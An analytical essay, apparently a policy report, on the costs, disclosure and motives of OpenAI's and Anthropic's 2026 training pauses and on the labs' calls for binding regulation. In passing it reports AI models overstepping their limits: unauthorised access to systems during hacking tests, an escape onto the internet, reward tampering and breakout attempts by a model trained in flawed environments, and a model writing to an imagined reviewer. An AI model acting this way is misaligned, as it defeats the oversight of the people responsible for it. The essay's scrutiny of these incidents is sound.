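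Stopping the internal use of models slows research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If OpenAI had stopped all of its agents for six days, it would have lost the equivalent of more than 18 days of work for each researcher. The real loss was smaller, since the pause covered only the most capable models and only their use with tools. Customers and investors could not have seen this loss, and its size also depends on how OpenAI measures research output.

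### When the model ships a month late

The estimate changes greatly if the pause delays a product. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, equivalent to growth of about 13% a month. If that continued, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $24.4 billion. Now suppose all the growth depends on new models and the next one is a month late, so that revenue runs a month behind throughout the quarter:

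$24.4 billion ÷ 1.13 ≈ $21.6 billion

The lab loses about $2.8 billion in sales, or 28 times the rent on 100,000 chips for two weeks. If 40% of those sales would have been profit, it loses $1.1 billion in profit, which is close to the $1 billion a month assumed in the earlier examples. If only a third of the growth depends on new models, the lost sales fall to roughly $1 billion. The lab would also keep losing sales in later quarters unless it caught up.

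A two-week halt may delay a model by less than two weeks, because the lab may be able to catch up by adding chips or the work may have been waiting for something else. But if a run has to start again, the delay could easily be longer than the halt. An outsider who knows only that a lab stopped for two weeks could therefore reasonably put the cost at $27 million or at $2.8 billion in sales.

The competitive position a lab loses is even harder to estimate, and it is probably the largest loss from a long pause. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning that its models take over the work of improving their successors. If that is right, a lab that falls behind at the wrong moment might never catch up. Measuring the loss would require knowing where the lab would have ended up without the pause, which nobody can observe.

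A simple comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic before and after OpenAI's August 2026 slowdown could mislead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted after the slowdown that the two labs might end up on different release timetables. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, so someone making this comparison might conclude that pausing had helped OpenAI.

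With only OpenAI and Anthropic to compare, and several explanations for their results, outsiders have no good way to isolate the effect of a pause. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive and that people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models. He also mentions customers' concerns about how Anthropic retained their data, and a claim that usage dips in summer. OpenAI might have gained even more if it had never slowed down.

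### What Anthropic told investors

A company's statements to investors deserve more trust than its blog posts, because American law lets buyers of newly listed shares sue over materially false or misleading statements in the registration document, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the regulator does not check the facts for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell its shares, states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy.

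The threat of lawsuits deters companies from hiding risks more than from exaggerating them, because investors sue when a hidden risk loses them money, but almost nobody sues over an overstated one. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, has 50,400.

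Opinions differ on how frank Anthropic was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. They include a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions seem fair, since the filing is extraordinary by Wall Street's standards but rather mild for Anthropic.

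Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to very little on slowing down. He concludes that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. That would limit how much of its competitive position Anthropic gives up voluntarily. If it later stopped alone for six months, it would be going well beyond what the filing gave investors and critics reason to expect.

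EconoTimes reported on November 19 that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model, to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. This is the prospectus's most useful disclosure for judging cost, because a statement about a past event is easier to prove false than a warning about what might happen. But Anthropic put the cost of training a frontier model only at "many millions of dollars", so investors learned how long the delay lasted but not what it cost.

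This was probably the same delay that Amodei announced on November 30, since the length and one of the reasons match. If so, attentive investors had known about it for at least 11 days, and the jump in Anthropic's shares after his essay is even weaker evidence of what they thought the delay would cost.

A fall in the share price would also put less pressure on Anthropic's leaders than on those of most companies. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so unhappy investors could not simply outvote them and restart training. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. These arrangements make a long pause easier to carry out, but they don't reduce its cost to the founders, whose own shares would still lose value.

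Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish results every quarter, and investors can look for a slowdown in sales after a pause. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend mostly on what it chooses to release and on leaks to newspapers. The cost of the same pause would therefore be easier to estimate at Anthropic, though even quarterly accounts combine the effect of a pause with everything else affecting the business.

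### Customers, electricity and auditors

Usage figures are available sooner than financial accounts. Some payment companies publish data on which AI services businesses subscribe to, and some services that route requests between models publish each model's traffic. These data can show within weeks that customers are leaving a lab. They would not have shown any departures in September, because OpenAI's products kept working. After a longer pause, they would show a loss only once a competitor offered something better.

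Electricity use looks more promising because it is hard to hide, but it would clearly reveal a pause only if the lab left its chips idle. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. The power company would notice if they all went idle, though it would not normally publish this. If the lab instead used the chips to serve customers, they would still draw plenty of power. Serving customers is especially hard to tell apart from reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, because the chips do much the same work in both cases.

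An outside auditor could settle the question by reading the lab's records of which jobs ran on which chips, and could report the number of idle hours without revealing anything about the models. This would give outsiders a reliable figure for the hardware cost, and perhaps for the work lost in an abandoned run. It would not help much in measuring the lab's lost competitive position, because the records show only what the lab did, and the lab could easily inflate its forecasts of what it would otherwise have achieved.

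### The market fall of September 14

Global markets dipped on the Monday after Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown. Olson does not say how large the dip was, but attributes it to investors wondering how a slowdown in AI, one of the few reliable sources of economic growth that year, would affect economies around the world.

If his explanation is right, investors took the calls seriously enough to sell shares. That is some evidence that the market as a whole didn't dismiss the calls as hype. Investors could still have seen them as an attempt to build a regulatory moat, because a slowdown that protected the leading labs could hurt the companies that sell them chips and build their data centres, and those companies make up much more of the market than the labs do.

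The fall can't show how much the labs themselves stood to lose. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by then, and Google and SpaceX have large businesses besides AI. The leaders had also called for everyone to slow down, which would set each lab back much less against its rivals than stopping alone. Outsiders can see one drawback of the joint call, since TechSpot reports that Altman's support for it helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

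To estimate the cost of a lone pause, outsiders would want to see the pausing lab's value fall and its competitors' values rise on a day without other important news. The labs don't strictly need to be publicly traded for this comparison. Before Anthropic listed, traders on prediction markets were already betting on its value, and Mowshowitz notes that it fell only about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. But OpenAI announced its September pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, so even a perfect market price for the company would not have separated the cost of the pause from that of the scandal.

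## Duration, scope and timing in the pauses of 2026

Outsiders can rarely estimate what a pause cost a lab, but they can usually find out how long it lasted, what it covered, what triggered it and when the lab disclosed it. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work twice in 2026, and the four pauses differ enough on these points to be worth comparing.

### The training environments Anthropic switched off

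On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured an outside organisation's test environment. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in another test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

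Anthropic disclosed its response on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had briefly suspended its own tests too. It had also stopped training those models for several weeks in its "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings, such as a computer network, where a model attempts tasks). Engineers used the time to build a program to monitor for escape attempts. By August 31 most of the reinforcement learning had restarted, though some environments still needed human review or a better version of the program.

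Anthropic's pause was narrower than the press coverage suggested. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, but the company's statement mentioned only the riskier environments. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

Anthropic gave some evidence that bad environments can produce this kind of behaviour. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its enclosure, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own reward, though it had behaved much better before this training. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the 80 environments may not have been the ones it had paused, but the result makes the pause look like a sensible precaution.

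The reactions were mostly about lateness. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wrote "Next time let's do it proactively". *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, responded "Oh, good. They noticed." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

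### The delay to the next Claude

Anthropic's second pause delayed pre-training until January and was not tied to an incident. Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company had recently decided its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it then had. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the accompanying 14-day wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. She also reports that Anthropic had held back general releases of new frontier models while it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. This measure delayed some launches but attracted less attention.

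Several sceptics responded within hours in the comments on another LessWrong post, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and would now spend the time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. This is a mild version of the cover reading because it requires only a convenient gap in the schedule, not a failed run.

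Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if Anthropic were racing ahead under cover of such a public statement, somebody would blow the whistle. That is a good argument against a secret run in December, because many employees would know about it. It is weaker against Archimedes' suspicion, because start dates for large projects often slip and few employees could say confidently that the November date had never been firm.

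A third commenter worried that the six-week delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. The timing is weak evidence of anything, since any delay of about that length starting in November would end then too.

### The four pauses side by side

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra jobs | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and hacking tests, for unreleased models | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | The start of pre-training for the next model |
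| What continued | Smaller training runs and some Astra work | Reinforcement learning in lower-risk environments | Work on less capable models | Other research and development |
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | "Several weeks", and longer for some environments | Six to eleven days | At least six weeks |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, Astra's hacking ability and rapid research progress | Three incidents in hacking tests, and a fourth at the UK institute | A model's escape onto the internet | None, according to Amodei |
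| Disclosure | After the two weeks, but during the rest | After most of it had ended | During the pause, but three weeks after the restart | During the delay |
| Products | GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the announcement | Claude Fable 5.1 came out at about the time of the disclosure | ChatGPT ran as normal | Existing Claude models stayed on sale |

### Six weeks on the calendar and six weeks in a race

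Labs release models at irregular intervals, so a short halt can go unnoticed. If a lab usually releases a model every 8 to 12 weeks, customers will see nothing unusual when a two-week halt moves the next release from week 9 to week 11. A six-month halt would leave a gap where they expected two or three models. Labs start pre-training less often than they release models, so a six-week delay at that stage is even easier to mistake for ordinary scheduling.

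A lab that is three months ahead of its competitors loses almost half its lead if it pauses for six weeks. Amodei could therefore be right that the delay was substantial, even if Archimedes is right that an outsider had no way to tell it from a normal cycle.

However, Anthropic probably gave up much less than six weeks of progress, because the rest of its research continued. Using a forecasting model, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they thought this was slightly too low. They expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

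If these estimates are roughly right, the headline measure was the easier one to fake. Anthropic's engineers still get six weeks to work on security and alignment, however much other research continues, so the estimates don't show that the delay was pointless.

The 14-day wait has its own weaknesses as a signal. Anthropic can sell the new model during those two weeks, and its researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would speed up their work by 10%, they lose about 1.4 days of research per wait. Anthropic also decides for itself which models "advance the frontier". Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, repeats Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

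Häggström thought the wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its own AI, and calculated that the wait would give humanity 84 more days. His complaint and Lifland's differ from Archimedes'. Neither Häggström nor Lifland doubts that Anthropic will do what it announced, and a longer pause would answer their complaints even if nobody could verify Anthropic's motive.

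### Products, features and narrow halts

None of the four pauses took an existing product off the market. A lab that stops training but continues selling keeps nearly all of its current revenue. Both labs also released a major model within weeks of their summer pauses. Of the measures in Amodei's essay, the one that delayed launches was the most likely to have cost Anthropic sales quickly.

Anthropic's August statement also describes a spring disruption that affected more of the business. In April, when the company moved the 150 product engineers to security work, its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and returned those to use only after fixing them. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning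 to their old jobs.

In some ways this pause is harder to dismiss than the one that made headlines. It held back features that customers might have paid for, it began months before the July incidents became public, and it seems to have brought Anthropic little publicity until August. But the company also had ordinary reasons to pause. Messy code had accumulated, and staff were creating environments faster than the review system could check them. A model that learns to cheat in training is also both a worse product and more dangerous. In February Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview for much the same reason, after the model began addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

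A narrow halt can also count in a lab's favour. An engineer worried about bad behaviour would stop the environments most likely to teach it, whereas a lab that wanted attention would prefer to announce that it had paused training. Anthropic described its summer pause more modestly than the newspapers did, which is mild evidence against dismissing it as hype.

### After an incident, or before one

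A pause that follows an embarrassing incident may be damage control. In the earlier model of a pause, a scandal raises G, the value of being believed, because the lab must reassure customers and placate regulators. A cynical lab would therefore sacrifice more than usual for a pause. But the incident also gives a sincere lab better reason to stop, so a pause after an incident is weak evidence about the lab's motives.

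OpenAI's pause in September revealed more about the danger. The company explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The escape proved that assumption false. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This is bad publicity, but also a specific failure that other people can examine.

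Anthropic's November delay was closer to what Roon had asked for. There was no fresh scandal, so damage control is a less natural explanation, although customers and officials would still have remembered the summer's incidents. However, a pause with no incident gives outsiders nothing to inspect. Anthropic said it had fallen short of the standard its next model would need, but only people inside the company could say by how much, or whether six weeks was a reasonable time to fix it.

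### What a leader gives up

Some customers pay for a lab's model because it is the best, and the lab will lose some of them if a rival overtakes it. A lab in third place has fewer such customers to lose. Suppose having the best model is worth an extra $1 billion a month. A leader that is one month ahead and pauses for three months ends up two months behind, and loses that $1 billion every month until it regains first place. A lab that was already behind loses none of it, though pausing hurts its chances of ever taking the lead.

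Anthropic was arguably the leading lab in the autumn. Karpf wrote in September that it had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. But its rivals were close behind. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's work on improving itself. A delay is riskier for a lab in that position than for one with a year's lead.

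The competitive effect of a pause, though, depends on how much time a lab loses relative to its rivals. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, who defended the delay, remarked that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. OpenAI's two short halts total 20 to 25 days, and it had kept its largest run on hold for longer. If OpenAI lost about three weeks in total, Anthropic's six-week delay set it back about three weeks relative to OpenAI and six relative to Google.

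### Pauses that nobody knew about

In mid-August, just after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it had no immediate need for one as long as it followed its safeguards. Yet Anthropic's own pause of "several weeks", which was mostly over by August 31, had very probably begun by then. The two don't strictly conflict, because the argument concerned advances in capability and the pause was a response to the incidents, but the argument would still have misled readers at the time.

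The lab's silence counts against the hype reading, because a lab that wanted credit for caution would probably not have let its main competitor have the headlines to itself for nearly two weeks. But when a lab reveals a pause only afterwards, it makes no promise that it could break, and outsiders cannot check on the work while it is stopped. The lab can also choose which pauses to reveal. If it interrupts five training runs in a year, it can describe the one with the most creditable explanation and never mention the others.

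If a lab discloses a pause while it is under way, employees and journalists can contradict its account, and an early restart would be embarrassing. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was under way, but lost some of the benefit by waiting three weeks to mention the restart. Anthropic handled disclosure best of the four with its November delay, because Amodei gave a month for the restart and said what might postpone it. But the original start date had probably passed before anyone heard about the delay. A lab could remove doubt about the original date by telling an outsider when it plans to start a run, before deciding whether to delay it.

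### The pause that would be hardest to dismiss

Suppose the leading lab, only two or three months ahead, stops training its next model although nothing has gone wrong. It also holds back a finished model that customers are expecting, and bars its researchers from using it to build the next one. It announces all this on the first day, doesn't boast about the withheld model, and uses the idle chips for safety work instead of renting them out. The pause lasts six months, long enough for competitors to release better models.

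Publicity could not easily explain such a pause, since the lab would still be losing customers long after press coverage had ended. Ordinary scheduling couldn't explain a missing generation of models, and the lab would have no scandal to distract from. A failed training run would remain possible, but it wouldn't explain why the lab was also withholding a finished product. The prospect of a valuable enough law could still explain the pause, though a lab with such a short lead would lose most of the advantage the law might protect.

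The obvious objection is that no lab would choose such a pause. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical future Anthropic whose safety policy forces it to delay a model while it has a two-month lead. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day. At that rate, a six-month pause would cost $360 billion, almost a quarter of what Anthropic was worth when it listed. The company tries the cheapest remedies first, such as adjusting the model's internal workings and adding more monitoring. A sincere lab would probably do the same, so one would expect it to take partial measures most of the time.

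A lab could also refuse for reasons other than money. RogerDearnaley supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and only 60% if another lab does, in which case Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. Häggström rejects this reasoning and thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. A sincere person could hold either view.

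Someone who refuses to believe anything short of the six-month pause will therefore disbelieve sincere and cynical labs alike. But a sincere lab could easily match some of that pause's features. It could announce a halt on the first day, report the restart promptly and not boast about the paused model, and observers can reasonably expect this of even a two-week pause.

The right length for a pause is harder to judge because it depends on the problem. According to Axios, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued in August that pacing means giving yourself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than a fixed delay. By that measure, six weeks could be more than enough or far too little.

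## Whether asking for binding rules invites the suspicion of a moat

If a lab pauses without asking the government for anything, its rivals keep working and may take its place. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* likewise argues that if only the United States paused, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and then pass them, and the danger of rogue AI would come from China instead. If the lab asks for rules that bind everyone, it protects itself against being overtaken, but critics can then suspect that this protection is why it wants the rules.

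How much a request for binding rules should raise suspicion depends on how often sincere labs would make one. Suppose 100 labs pause, 50 of them sincere and 50 seeking a moat. All 50 moat-seekers ask for rules, because otherwise the pause gets them nothing. If 45 of the sincere labs also ask, moat-seekers make 50 of the 95 requests, or 53%, which is barely more than their 50% share of the labs. If only 10 of the sincere labs ask, moat-seekers make 50 of the 60 requests, or 83%.

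A critic who treats a request for binding rules as strong evidence of a moat therefore assumes that most sincere labs would keep quiet. That is hard to believe, because a lab that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic has no reason to think it would be safe in a competitor's hands. Silence would be much better evidence against the moat reading, provided the lab wasn't lobbying in private, but few labs, sincere or self-interested, would stay silent.

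### From the staff letter to the five principles

Anthropic asked for binding rules months before it delayed a model. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, as Quartz reported. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI had worked out preemption, the override of state laws by a federal one, far more fully than the tests and thresholds its plan depended on. Preemption would spare a lab from stricter state laws, so this emphasis counts somewhat against OpenAI.

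The next request came on July 28, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It is hard to see the request as a moat, because developing such tools doesn't keep anyone out of the market, but signing the letter also committed nobody to anything.

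Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing three steps. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with China. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay the same day, though Berkowitz quotes Hassabis as saying that "the details need working through". On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen.

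No law had followed by November 30, when Amodei published five principles for legislation. He presented Anthropic's own measures, including the delay to its next model, as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. A moat requires a specific rule with specific exemptions, so critics had more grounds for alleging one in November than in July.

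### What Sacks, Gurley and Karpf object to

Most of the replies used the phrase "regulatory capture", but their authors were worried about different things.

Sacks fears that the rules would be too heavy for small companies. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In September Sacks told the labs that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". As Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he rejected two things he thought they wanted in return: a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process to replace product liability.

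In his reply to the November essay, he wrote that the proposals imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is the argument about raising rivals' costs, and it is sound wherever the small companies have to pay those costs.

In September, Sacks dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic slowed down slightly in November, but it also asked for a law in the essay announcing the delay, so it met only half of his challenge. Sacks's reply was about the proposed law, so it doesn't show how he would have reacted to the delay alone.

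Gurley has made a similar complaint for years. In 2023 he had a conference audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). But his post of September 16, 2026, was about regulators that are too friendly with the companies they regulate. *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), reports that he had been studying the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He wrote that investigators blamed regulatory capture in both cases. He concluded that an AI regulator must have power over the companies and answer for its decisions, and that a friendly third party with many ties to them could not do the job.

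His examples support a more pessimistic conclusion than the one he drew. The Federal Aviation Administration and Japan's nuclear safety agency were government bodies with formal power over the companies they regulated, and both failed anyway, so legal authority may be necessary but isn't enough. The aviation example is especially awkward for Anthropic because the Institute for Security and Technology describes the company's June proposal as an FAA-style testing regime.

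Karpf starts by assuming that Amodei means what he says. He objects that the September proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since the government would require other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. He also expects Anthropic to revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks evaluators would be too dependent on the labs, and compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

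No single request could satisfy all three critics. A strong public agency that licensed models and could shut down a training run would largely meet Gurley's and Karpf's objections, but Sacks would see it as the DMV for AI. If the labs relied on voluntary outside checks instead, Sacks would object less but Karpf would object more. A lab therefore has to choose which version of the regulatory capture charge to address.

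### "Without sacrificing commercial advantage"

Amodei wrote in his September essay that a coordinated strategy would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a statement that bears directly on his motives.

This is a good argument for the plan. A chief executive who wants competitors to slow down has to persuade them it won't ruin them, and politicians worried about China need the same reassurance. But it also makes support for the plan weak evidence of motive, because even a cynical lab that refused to slow down alone, when that would hurt it badly, would join a shared slowdown that hurt it little.

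The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis therefore reveal little about any of them, because each was agreeing to a slowdown that would also apply to the others. Amodei wasn't being inconsistent when he later called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial", because Anthropic was delaying alone. Although the delay was small, it is the better evidence of his motives because the September sentence doesn't apply to it.

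The sentence may also be too optimistic about the leading lab. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a follower, and a new rule halves the speed at which anyone at the frontier can improve. The follower is not at the frontier, so it continues at full speed. It gains half a month on the leader every month and catches up after a year, so the leader loses its whole advantage because of a rule it asked for. The leader could keep its lead only if the rule also slowed the companies behind it, and asking for that would be much stronger evidence of a moat than asking to slow the frontier.

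A slowdown that applies only to the frontier favours everyone who hasn't reached it, a point many commentators miss. The blogger Trent (2026), for example, wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". The advantage to those behind the frontier could help to explain why a trailing lab would support the plan, as it could for the 2023 letter.

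Sacks's remark about a cartel concerns how the labs would slow down. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the labs wanted. If Congress instead set the pace by law, competitors would not have to agree on it among themselves, which would remove the cartel problem but not the worry about what the law contained.

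### Who falls under the threshold

An exemption for small companies is the most direct answer to Sacks. The usual model is California's SB 53, which has a $500 million revenue threshold. Parekh describes the November proposals as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exclude nearly all start-ups, though this depends on where the law sets the cutoff.

An earlier bill gives Sacks some support. In October he posted that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, as a frontier model. To see how much that would cost to reach, suppose a modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations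 a second and rents for $3 an hour:

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours

2.8 million × $3 ≈ $8.3 million

A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price will fall as chips improve. If the bill had no separate test of a company's size, Sacks was right about its reach. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53 uses, would raise the price to about $83 million, and a revenue threshold would protect small companies even after computing became cheaper.

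Sacks also raised the problem of custom models. Many businesses adapt a large model that another company trained, and a law would have to specify whether the business that adapts the model counts as its developer. If so, a small firm could take on the legal duties of a frontier lab after spending a few thousand dollars. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if those duties stayed with the company that trained the original model.

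A generous exemption weakens the suspicion of a moat but may also make the rule less safe. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A lab might have a good safety reason to include these models, but it would still look like it was trying to crush its small competitors. The best solution is probably to base developers' duties on what their models can do in tests and to have the government pay for testing small companies' models. The large labs would then gain nothing from the cost of compliance.

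### State laws, liability and the choice of regulator

Amodei's position on state laws has moved against Anthropic's apparent interest. In an October 2025 statement, he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. In November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further "in most areas". Karpf predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they became inconvenient, but this revision exposes the company to more rules.

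Supporting state AI laws staying in place is good evidence that a lab isn't seeking lenient treatment, but it is weaker evidence that the lab doesn't want a moat, because complying with many different laws is also a fixed cost. If 20 states each passed a different AI law, Anthropic could hire lawyers for every one, while a start-up might not be able to. The evidence against a moat would be stronger if the state laws had revenue exemptions like California's.

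The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, may test Amodei's commitment. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the draft. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. If Anthropic backed broad preemption in return for rules it liked, it would give up the part of its November position that was hardest to explain as self-interest.

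Amodei answered Sacks's September objection fairly directly on liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Under that approach, a lab that passed every required test could still lose a lawsuit over harm its model caused. A company that cared only about its profits would want compliance to shield it from such lawsuits.

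However, Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. European rules will soon be stricter. Constantin notes that from December 9 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Amodei's proposal would leave labs as exposed to lawsuits as they are now.

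The choice of regulator matters most to Gurley and Karpf. As Parekh describes the November plan, a public agency or private testers holding a licence would examine each model, and they could stop a lab from training it as well as from releasing it. Voluntary evaluators have far less authority. But if each lab could choose its own tester from a list, testers would compete for business by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 crash. A government agency could avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a levy on all the labs. Anthropic would give up very little by proposing this, and its critics would have one fewer reason to distrust it.

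### The five proposals tested

The table compares the burden each November proposal would place on Anthropic with its effect on competitors, assuming that Anthropic is in the lead and that the law exempts small companies.

| Proposal | Extra cost to Anthropic | Effect on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | Low, since it already publishes risk reports | Other large labs would have to match its practice |
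| Testing and auditing, with power to block a model | Low if its models pass, very high if one fails | About the same for every large lab |
| Embedded evaluators | Low, since it has already admitted METR | Other large labs would have to admit outsiders |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | High, because the leader makes such models first | Followers could catch up during the wait |
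| Capability thresholds that a lab may cross only with matching safety gains | High, because the leader reaches them first | Followers would have longer to prepare |

Karpf's complaint fits the risk assessments and the embedded evaluators. Anthropic would be asking the government to make everyone else do what Anthropic already does, while spending almost nothing extra itself. The advantage would still be small, since its large competitors can afford the same measures. The main commercial benefit would be that Anthropic no longer bore the inconvenience alone.

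Amodei's proposed waiting period and thresholds don't fit well with the suspicion of a moat, because an executive who only wanted to protect Anthropic's lead would have left them out. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model speeds up Anthropic's research by 10%, Anthropic would lose 7.5 days of progress per model during a 75-day wait. A lab a few months behind might lose nothing, because its models wouldn't advance the frontier.

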